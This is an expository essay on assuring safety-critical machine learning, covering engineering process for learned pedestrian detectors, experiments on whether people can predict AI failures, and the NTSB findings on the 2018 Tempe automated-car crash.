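# Predictable behaviour in safety-critical machine learning, and the limits of current modelling and development tools

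## What it means to be certain of a system's behaviour, and the engineering tools meant to provide it

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, radiation therapy machines and car brakes. Engineers have spent decades developing a strict way to build such systems, and the record is good. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report by a committee of the US science academies, cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets so low that a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

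Many safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, a car might use a neural network to find pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera, and brake automatically when the network detects one in the car's path. People dispute whether those who rely on such a car need to be certain beforehand how it will behave and how well it will perform. They also dispute whether the tools engineers now use to model, design, test and verify safety-critical systems can provide that certainty when a system has a learned component.

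The people who rely on an automatic emergency brake include the engineer who fits its detector into the car, the assessor who approves the car, the driver and the pedestrian. The engineer must know at what distance, and in what light, the detector reports a pedestrian, because the brake needs a certain length of road to work in. She must also know whether misses come singly or in runs. At thirty images a second, a single miss barely delays the brake, but thirty in a row delay it by a second. The assessor needs a figure for missed pedestrians, another for braking at nothing, and a reason to believe both figures across the whole operational design domain (the road types, weather and light in which the system is supposed to work). The driver needs to know when not to count on the brake, but he cannot act as its backup. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that an emergency brake has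 to act faster than a human can, and that a brake that engages wrongly can itself cause severe harm. The National Academies leave the decision to use a new technology to its users and ask developers to disclose their data and test methods so that users can judge the risks. The pedestrian also relies on the brake but has no say in that decision.

Knowing what a system will do in a given situation is different from knowing its performance, which is how often it does the right thing over many situations. If situations of kind *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of all encounters with pedestrians, and a car's detector misses a fraction *eᵢ* of the pedestrians in them, its overall miss rate is the sum of *pᵢeᵢ*. For example, if 95 percent of encounters happen by day, with 0.5 percent of pedestrians missed, and 5 percent by night, with 10.5 percent missed, the average miss rate is 1 percent. For drivers who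 have 30 percent of their encounters at night, the average rises to 3.5 percent, although the detector is the same. An assessor can therefore know the average exactly without knowing what the car will do on an unlit road. An engineer who knows of a hundred particular scenes where the detector fails may still not know how often drivers meet them.

### A brake that follows written rules

Engineers usually draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. The left arm runs down from hazards and requirements through design to code. The right arm runs back up through a series of tests, each of which checks the work at the same height on the left. The V-model is meant to catch mistakes early, because an error in the requirements costs far more to fix once the system exists.

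An anti-lock brake is an example of a system with no learned components. When a driver brakes hard, a wheel can lock, meaning that it stops turning while the car is still moving, and a locked wheel cannot steer the car. The controller computes the wheel's slip, *s* = (*v* − *ωr*)/*v*, where *v* is the car's speed, *ω* the wheel's rotation rate and *r* its radius. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. The controller might release brake pressure when *s* rises above 0.2 and restore it when *s* falls back.

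Work starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the brake could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study, engineers consider what would happen if each signal were late, wrong or absent. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from a broken part and trace the consequences upward. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they look for commands that would be unsafe in their context even if every part worked. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applied all three methods to a conventional hydraulic brake system with anti-lock and stability control, and developed test scenarios from the results. An obvious hazard for the anti-lock function is that the controller releases pressure when no wheel is locking, so the car fails to slow. Under the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often drivers are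 exposed to it and how well they could control it. A report from the US Federal Transit Administration, FTA (2020), applied the same rating to newer functions, including automatic emergency braking and other driver assistance for buses.

Engineers use the hazards to derive requirements, which describe what must happen in the world. From these they write a specification, which states what the component must do precisely enough to check the component against it. One entry might be "The controller shall not hold pressure off a wheel for more than a tenth of a second unless slip exceeds 0.2". Engineers record the parts, functions and requirements, and the links between them, in system modelling languages, which are sets of diagrams with fixed meanings. In the design stage, they separate the few elements that safety depends on from everything else and keep those few small. They run the design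 on a simulated car on simulated ice before any car exists, and then a programmer writes the code.

Engineers test the code unit by unit, then the assembled controller, then the car on a track, and they link each test to the requirement it checks. Formal verification can go further by proving that a model of the controller obeys a property for every input in a stated set. Once the car is on the road, a runtime monitor checks for faults. If a wheel sensor gives an impossible reading, the monitor switches off the anti-lock function and lights a warning lamp, leaving the driver with ordinary brakes. A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument for the assessor.

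*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reduces checking a system to three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification captures the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything in the implementation that no requirement calls for is harmless. Tests alone cannot justify confidence in the result, because the failure rates in question are so low that no feasible amount of testing would reveal them. That confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works. A reviewer can read the anti-lock rule, follow the slip value through the code, and predict what the brake will do at *s* = 0.21 on a road where no one has tested it.

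### The same process with a learned detector

For the pedestrian detector, the trouble with the V starts at the specification. Nobody knows how to write a rule for "this image contains a pedestrian" comparable to the rule about slip. Instead, developers collect images, people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs closely match the boxes. As the National Academies put it, the set of training examples is the specification, and it is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every image a camera might deliver. Safety then depends on the network behaving smoothly between its examples, so that an image lying between two known ones gets an answer between theirs. Filling the gaps with more examples is hard because, as Rueß and Burton note, sorting the operating conditions by *n* yes-or-no features gives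 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty such features (night, rain, umbrella, pushchair and so on) already give more than a million combinations, each of which would need its own images.

At the bottom of the V there is still code, but reading it no longer helps predict the system's behaviour. Much the same program could run a network that finds tumours. The detector's response to a child in a yellow raincoat depends on the trained numbers, and inspecting them cannot at present reveal gaps in the training data. Networks also pick up regularities that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The links from test to requirement also become much less useful. When a test shows that the detector misses a wheelchair user, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedy is to add images and train again,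 which may also change the detector's other answers.

A neural network with fixed parameters should give the same answer to the same image every time, so it is slightly misleading to describe its unpredictability as non-determinism, as people often do. The network is unpredictable because nobody can tell what its answer will be without running it, and a camera on a moving car practically never delivers the same image twice.

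Finally, the errors are statistical. Training minimises total error over the examples but rarely brings it to zero, and even zero error there would not guarantee zero error on new images. The National Academies illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety requirements with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, where an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent. Safety standards for software allow critical subsystems to fail only at rates below one in a billion. The National Academies' summary gives the best ImageNet accuracy as 97.0 percent, a figure from a 2019 paper that was already old when they printed it. The gap is real, but a benchmark does not show its size, because the ImageNet rate counts mislabelled photographs and the safety rate counts dangerous failures of a whole subsystem. A detector also gets many images of the same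 pedestrian. If its misses were independent of each other, a 3 percent miss rate per image would produce ten misses in a row less than once in a quadrillion tries. They are not independent, because the glare or dark coat that hides someone in one image is still there in the next.

Uncertainty can be divided by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. The training set held few people on crutches, for instance, and adding more would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from camera noise, human labelling mistakes and things the sensors do not record, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it. The National Academies recommend estimating epistemic uncertainty with ensembles (several networks trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the measure) or with Bayesian methods, which keep a range of plausible values for the network's parameters where ordinary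 training settles on one. A simpler method is to plot accuracy against the amount of training data. If this learning curve is still rising, more data will help. Output probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1 on images held back from training indicate aleatoric uncertainty. Better cameras and more careful labelling can reduce some of it, but no camera can remove the uncertainty about what is hidden behind a parked van.

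The committee keeps the V-model but rebuilds it around scenarios. Engineers break the operational design domain down into a catalogue of situations, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain, and set an accuracy target and a data requirement for each. The training data then no longer mirrors how often each situation occurs on the road, and the learning algorithm cannot improve its results on common scenes at the expense of rare ones. A separate team collects its own data for the tests. Each learned component also has an uncertainty estimate and a detector for novel inputs, and the system as a whole has a detector for when the car has left its design domain.

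This approach is weaker when the companion components are also learned, as they may be. A fog detector that works from camera images makes errors too. Worse, engineers can test a novelty detector only on the novel inputs they already have, and the measured performance holds only if future ones are similar. According to the National Academies, nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The tests on the right arm of the V-model therefore have nothing to check against at that level.

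### The two claims and the five principles

The National Academies committee's report describes both the need for certainty and the failure of current tools to provide it. In current practice, it says, safety analysis "depends on the correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system". The committee finds that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

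This is a committee's considered judgement, not a measurement, and it covers knowledge only up to the end of 2024. Later work has not overturned it. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a July preprint that has not passed peer review, still lists probabilistic behaviour, dependence on data, limited explainability and adaptation as problems for traditional methods. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, start from gaps that engineers must close before autonomous AI systems reach integrity comparable with conventional ones. They look for the causes in the uncertainty of the safety argument itself, and claim only that their proposed extensions "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

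Comparing the detector with the five principles in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* is a good way to see where such gaps lie. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly drew these principles from safety standards and best practice, and regard them as constant across domains, the "immutable core" of any argument that software is safe. The anti-lock brake can satisfy all five.

Software safety requirements must first address how the software could contribute to a hazard. For the brake, this means a finite list of wrong commands, but for the detector it depends on which pedestrians the network misses and in which conditions, and the possible conditions on an open road are endless. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the function people intend and the one they manage to specify.

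Engineers must then preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones. "Do not hit pedestrians" has to become a requirement on the network, and Rueß and Burton sketch a mathematical way to derive it. They start with the set *S* of safe states of the car and its surroundings, then work backwards through the controller, which is ordinary software, to find every internal representation of the scene from which its actions keep the car inside *S*. They write this set of representations as *wp*(*controller*)(*S*), for "weakest precondition". The detector's specification is then that *perception*(*x*) must lie in this set for every *x* in *S*. But *x* is a street and *perception*(*x*) is a data structure, so checking this first requires a formal description of which streets contain a pedestrian, and that description is still missing. Rueß and Burton call these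 initial ideas that need further development.

Developers must also show that the software satisfies its requirements. The National Academies say that proofs are limited to narrow classes of input change and to networks smaller than those in use, so verification has to rely on testing instead, which was never enough by itself for the anti-lock brake.

Another principle is that engineers should find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design introduces and the requirements don't mention. In written code this might be a division by zero. In a network it might be the reliance on snow, or a weakness like the one shown in a well-known image reproduced by the National Academies, where a change too small to see makes a network label a school bus as an ostrich. Testers can look for such problems, but they have no list of places to check.

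The last principle requires confidence that the other four are met to match the risk the software carries. Emergency braking software carries a great deal of risk, but the evidence that it meets each of the four is weaker than for the anti-lock function.

None of this makes the principles wrong. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning is used for perception and decision-making. Hawkins and Habli, two of the three people who set out the principles, are among the co-authors, so they seem content to keep building on established practice.

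### The case for bounded uncertainty

Many engineers would object to the first claim as it stands, because nobody was ever certain about the anti-lock brake either. The National Academies write that "there is no perfect safety" and define safety as a risk below the level that society tolerates, which is in tension with their demand for complete knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose standard for understanding is as high as anyone's, express the outcome of classical assurance as a degree of confidence. An engineer who is 95 percent confident that the process has worked accepts a 5 percent chance that the system contains a fault. They also concede that hazard analysis is not an exact science.

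Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, uses the case of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993. The wind had veered to a tailwind during the final approach, nobody had told the pilots, and there was water on the runway. Kelly estimates that the aircraft was 750 metres along the runway at 170 knots with no braking, was braking twelve seconds later at 1,700 metres, and reached the end, at 2,800 metres, still doing about 70 knots. The aircraft's software used no machine learning. Its designers had written rules for when braking should begin, but the rules did not suit the conditions that afternoon. Specifying a controller completely does not guarantee that its designers have foreseen every condition it will meet.

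If certainty was always a matter of degree, perhaps the right response to a learned component is to measure its uncertainty and keep it within bounds, as Rueß and Burton propose. They treat a fully predictable system as the special case in which uncertainty is zero, and want engineers to make every other system as certain as is reasonably possible, by analogy with the British safety rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The car uses the uncertainty estimate while driving. If the position of an object ahead is uncertain, the car gathers more sensor data before manoeuvring. The National Academies give similar examples, in which the car slows down for an unidentified object 100 metres ahead, turns up its headlights, or leaves a wide margin around anything unfamiliar that might move.

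This is a serious alternative, and it is right that demanding to know every output in advance would rule out learned perception, as it would have ruled out the A320. But it mostly moves the need for certainty from the system's outputs to its stated confidence. A cautious car is safe only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that 99 percent of the claims it makes with 99 percent confidence turn out true. If the detector's companion predicts with that confidence that a pedestrian will head for one of three places, she must do so 99 times in 100 on the roads where people drive the car. The National Academies concede that calibration rests on an assumed distribution of those roads, although methods exist for adjusting it as conditions change.

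Another approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler, conventionally built guards that step in when it goes wrong. This works well for some functions. A monitor can, for example, check a proposed steering angle against the laws of motion without any machine learning. The approach works less well for the pedestrian detector, because a guard must itself perceive a pedestrian to notice that the detector missed one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards are difficult to build for self-driving cars without machine learning.

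Hedging is also less useful when there is less time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about seven seconds to reach an object 100 metres ahead, which is enough time to slow down, take more images and decide. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, the car has only 0.7 seconds, so it can only choose whether to brake, and either choice can injure someone if the detector is wrong.

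## Experiments on whether users can predict when a system will fail

A driver may have no time to react when her car's detector misses a pedestrian, but if she knows that the detector is poor after dark, she can drive more slowly then. This works only if the detector's failures follow a pattern and she can learn it. Experimenters have studied both conditions, mostly by having people at a screen decide repeatedly whether to accept a machine's answer.

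### Learning where a machine errs

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its "error boundary". They define a user's mental model as her belief about where that line runs. To see how people form such beliefs, they hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. A machine called Marvin labelled each object as defective or sound, and the worker could accept the label or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The experimenters drew the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn to spot defects unaided and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

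In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Workers came closer to the best possible score as the rounds went on, though not smoothly. After a costly mistake, one worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones and again on a small red one before distrusting small circles of any colour. Workers scored higher when a single condition described the errors ("red and square") than when two did ("red and square, or small and circular"). Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features.

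Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less regular. In some conditions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern but wrong only 85 or 70 percent of the time inside it. The share of workers who chose correctly still rose over time, although at 70 percent, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in some rounds when it was right. When Marvin also erred 15 percent of the time outside the pattern, the share who chose correctly stayed close to half and hardly improved.

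The payoffs may explain part of that last result. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its label earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Outside the pattern, *p* was 0.85, so accepting earned one cent on average. A worker who pressed the button every time gave up very little, so some workers may have learned the pattern and seen no point in using it. The scattered errors made the gain this small, since without them each acceptance outside the pattern would have earned four cents.

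The experimenters also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers as likely spam. Some of those people may have tried and failed to learn, so the published curves probably overstate how well people learn. There has been little follow-up work, and *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still finds that little research has compared different patterns of error.

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

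Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians for whom the emergency brake has to act, 200 of them at night. One detector misses 40 of the 200 at night and nobody by day. Another misses 4 percent of pedestrians at random, which comes to 32 by day and 8 at night. Both are 96 percent accurate. Suppose also that a driver who slows down and watches the road herself avoids nine in ten of the collisions the detector would have let happen, while a driver who relies on the brake avoids none. (These fractions are invented, to make the arithmetic easy.)

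| What the driver does | Collisions left, detector that fails at night | Collisions left, detector that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the brake everywhere | 40 | 40 |
| Slows down at night | 4 | 32.8 |
| Slows down everywhere | 4 | 4 |

With the detector that fails at night, the driver can prevent nine-tenths of the harm by taking care in a fifth of her encounters. If the detector fails at random, she has to take care in all of them, so the brake saves her no effort. An engineer can also use the night-time pattern by excluding night driving from the operational design domain, but if the misses are random, there is no such condition to exclude.

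The detector that fails at night is not always better. It is no safer for a driver who doesn't know about the weakness, and it misses more people the more she drives at night. All of the remaining risk falls on people who walk home from late shifts, who did not choose the detector.

### When an update moves the errors

A driver's knowledge of a detector can go out of date when the manufacturer replaces the detector. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible to the extent that the new model is still right wherever the old one was. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they summarise findings that updating to a more accurate model could worsen the joint performance of person and system if the new model introduced errors where people had learned to trust the old one.

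Suppose the manufacturer of the detector that fails at night releases a new version that misses 20 pedestrians in 1,000 instead of 40, but 15 of the 20 misses now happen by day. The new version is still right in 945 of the 960 encounters the old one got right, a compatibility of 98.4 percent. But the driver still slows down at night and relies on the brake by day. Her caution prevents nine-tenths of the collisions from the five night misses and none from the day misses, so collisions rise from four to 15.5 even though the detector misses half as many pedestrians.

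Bansal and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose a training objective that penalises errors the old model did not make, so that a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. This would be useful to a driver, but someone must first decide which of the old detector's successes she relies on.

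### Failures in unexpected places

Unlike Marvin's users, most people never get dozens of quick lessons in a row. They see a system do a few things and guess how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks. People saw whether a language model had answered one question correctly, and the study measured how this changed their view of how it would do on another. The guesses were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models' actual performance did not match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

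The most natural way to predict where a system will fail is by how difficult the task is. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on three families of language models (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) with sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-processing tasks. One group of people judged how hard the questions were, and another judged whether the models' answers were right. Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, but errors did not become improbable at any level of difficulty, except for GPT-4 on easy and medium science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Later models declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers instead.

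The people checking the answers did not make up for this. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums or to a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. They could tell when other questions were hard, but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

These results come from models that are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering, as current ones do. In a companion document, they collected dozens of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from late 2024. Those models are now old too, and the examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

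Newer studies disagree about whether models fail where people do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Human accuracy had a correlation of 0.668 with the share of models that answered correctly, after adjusting for question length. People were right 48.7 percent of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, compared with 84.6 percent on problems that at least three-quarters got right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday causal problems and found that similar changes caused errors in people and 46 open-weight models. Both could say that soup gets warmer when someone turns on the stove, but both did badly when asked what happens to soup left on the table.

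*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the difficulty of questions for humans matched their difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, less closely when the model was allowed more reasoning. At every reasoning setting, a small classifier using the model's internal activations from before it answered predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, found that model accuracy was generally higher on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

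The dangerous cases are failures on easy puzzles, and the Dutch result provides little evidence about them. Unexpected success on a hard puzzle does no harm by itself, but it could do harm indirectly if people see a model solve a problem they could not and then trust it with everything simpler. A correlation of 0.668 is high for this kind of study but accounts for less than half of the variation between problems. It would help someone choose which kinds of task to hand over, but it is weak guidance on whether to trust a particular answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

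Specialists may be better than other users at predicting when a system will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and asked human experts to rate how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the tasks the experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

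*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) studies the case closest to the pedestrian detector. In three experiments, participants watched image sequences of people moving near railway tracks while a system highlighted everyone it detected, and then rated the system. A miss lowered the rating by about 30 points even when the missed person was barely visible, and by only about 12 more when the person was easy to see. The ratings therefore depended much more on whether the system missed someone than on how surprising the miss was. An assessor who graded in the same way would give a detector little credit for failing only where people expect it to. However, the experiments measured ratings rather than decisions to rely on the system, and the participants had nothing to lose if it missed someone.

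### Whether the knowledge improves the joint result

A person and a machine working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *ChatBench* (2025) compared users answering questions alone, language models answering alone, and users working with the models. In several cases the pair did better than the user alone but worse than the model alone. A formula fitted to both solo scores predicted joint accuracy on individual questions poorly. Its predictions correlated with actual joint accuracy at 0.55 when users tried the question first and 0.63 when they went straight to the model. This suggests that an assessor who knows how well a driver and a detector each perform alone would still have to test them together.

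People who know a system's abilities better also seem to get better results with it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a large online study, the players who won more often with an AI partner also had better estimates of what it could do. But winning may have taught them what the AI could do, or skilful players may be better at both winning and judging their partner.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether telling people about a model's performance helps them use its advice. Their 272 participants judged whether individual Californians earned more than 80,000 dollars. A control group worked alone, and everyone else had advice from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. Some received only the advice. Others also saw the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or how often it had been right about similar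 people. To provide the last of these, the experimenters trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. Each kind of performance information improved people's results, and both confidence and accuracy on similar cases helped them tell good advice from bad. Accuracy on similar cases seemed to work slightly better.

The design made these gains hard to achieve. Eight of the 40 pieces of advice were wrong, and the experimenters chose them so that the information pointed to the error in four cases and away from it in the other four. A participant with no other knowledge who used the information perfectly could therefore have raised her score from 32 to 36. The comparison with people who had no AI help is weaker than the rest, because the experimenters recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

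Misplaced trust can do much more harm than this help did good. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. People that confident would have had little reason to look for errors.

### The unpredictable colleague

People work safely with co-pilots, nurses and bus drivers even though nobody can foresee every mistake they will make, so perhaps a detector should not be held to a stricter standard.

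When the same problems are hard for machines and people, as with the 160 reasoning problems, a user can judge a machine roughly as she would judge a person. But people judge machines this way even when their difficulties differ. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) recorded what people believed about their own abilities, other people's and those of AI agents. Participants overestimated the AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. They never formed a complete picture of the agents' particular strengths and weaknesses.

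A team can also protect itself against one person's lapse by having a second person check, because two people seldom overlook the same thing for the same reason. Ten thousand cars with the same network, however, will all tend to miss the same pedestrian. People also get to know a colleague over years in which he changes slowly, while a detector can change in every car overnight. Reliance on colleagues is therefore a good argument against demanding perfect foresight, but it gives little support for accepting errors without any pattern.

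### Explanations as a substitute

If a system explained each answer, users might catch its errors as they happened instead of having to predict them. But Bansal and colleagues note that an explanation can describe how a system works without showing when it will fail, and that checking the explanation can take as long as doing the task.

*From Use to Oversight* reports an experiment in which 48 people read different descriptions of a writing assistant, then used it to write job application letters. The assistant sometimes suggested ungrammatical phrases. Participants who had read about its inner structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The sample was small and the task was not safety-critical, but the understanding that explanations are supposed to give did not make these participants more vigilant.

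*General Scales* cites evidence that longer explanations made users more confident whether or not the answers were right. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people each answered 50 questions about the written reasoning that current language models produce before an answer. The paper concluded that people form a wrong account of the model's reasoning from these texts, even though the texts look like ideal explanations. Behzad and colleagues review several studies in which making a model more interpretable hardly changed people's willingness to trust it. They also cite one in which too much information led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often.

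Together, these findings give little reason to think that explaining how a system reaches its answers reduces over-reliance, and some reason to fear that it increases it. The income experiment gives better support for telling people where the system errs, though the gain was modest. A common weakness is that much of the evidence measures trust or confidence, and a person can trust a system more without accepting more of its mistakes.

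Explanations are more useful to an assessor, who has weeks to study them. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) examined a system that advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation. Explanation methods let clinicians check whether its predictions rested on medically sensible factors, and a safety case can cite the results. Jia and colleagues conclude that the methods are valuable but not sufficient by themselves. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) warn that an account of a system's behaviour that looks more complete than it is will add to unjustified trust. They also note that the user of an automated vehicle may not see its individual predictions. Even if a driver were shown an explanation with each decision, it would be useless when an emergency brake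 has 0.7 seconds to act.

### From the screen to the road

Learning when a system will fail was easier in all of these experiments than it is in a car. Marvin's users saw many errors in a short session and learned the correct answer after every choice, as did the people judging incomes. A driver might need her car's automatic emergency brake once in five years. If it fails 4 percent of the time, she would see one failure in 125 years of driving on average, so she cannot learn the pattern from experience, however simple it is.

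The participants also differ from professionals. Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts, and Bansal and colleagues' workers risked 16 cents on a mistake. A pilot or an intensive-care doctor has training, long experience with one machine and colleagues who pass on its quirks, all of which should help her predict failures. Fatigue, other duties and long stretches in which the machine is right should make it harder. The experiments don't show which influence is stronger, because none took place in a cockpit, a hospital ward or a moving car, and no participant was in the position of the safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test car killed a pedestrian.

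Experiments in which people failed to learn a system's errors probably apply to driving better than those in which they succeeded. If people with instant feedback and money at stake cannot learn a scattered pattern of errors, drivers who get almost no feedback are unlikely to learn one. Someone else would have to tell them about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test the system on different groups of cases and tell users how it does on each. A driver can act on a warning such as "This car often misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night", provided that the developers have found the weakness before she encounters it.

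## Accident investigations and records of deployed systems

Crash investigators often find weaknesses that developers missed. An automated car records what its sensors picked up and what its software computed, so investigators can reconstruct a failure to the tenth of a second. They cannot tell from one crash how often such failures happen, because estimating that requires the operating record of a whole fleet. Even a fleet with a record that looks excellent can still fail in a way nobody predicted.

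### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

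The car's sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its classification of her, mostly based on data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
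| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

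The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. This error mattered more because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lanes. The woman walked steadily towards the car's lane for more than four seconds, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed this. A correct classification would have helped only in part, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian long enough to use their speed.

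The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than a set limit. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software played no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, which it began to do 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

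The lost tracking history mattered because, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop in time. Full braking from that moment at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but Uber's limit on how fast the braking could build up would have kept it at about 35 mph.

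Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. It told her to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and watching a machine handle the same road that often gives a person some reason to stop watching. Video shows that she looked down towards the centre console 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. When police put an officer in clothes similar to the pedestrian's at the edge of the road, a colleague driving slowly towards her could see her from 637 feet.

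The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or reduce its severity, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, use Tempe as an example of tracing responsibility for a system with learned components. They warn that the human operator can become a "liability sink", blamed for outputs she did not create and may not understand well enough. The operator in Tempe plainly neglected her job, but Uber had designed a system that depended on her to notice an emergency without a warning.

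Uber could have found most of these problems without a crash. Any hazard analysis for a city street should rank pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk among the main hazards. At this site, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, as well as four signs telling people not to cross. Testing the tracking software alone, using a steadily moving object whose classification changed, would have revealed that the software lost the object's movement history when this happened. An engineer reviewing the braking rules should have worked out what the car would do if the operator was looking elsewhere.

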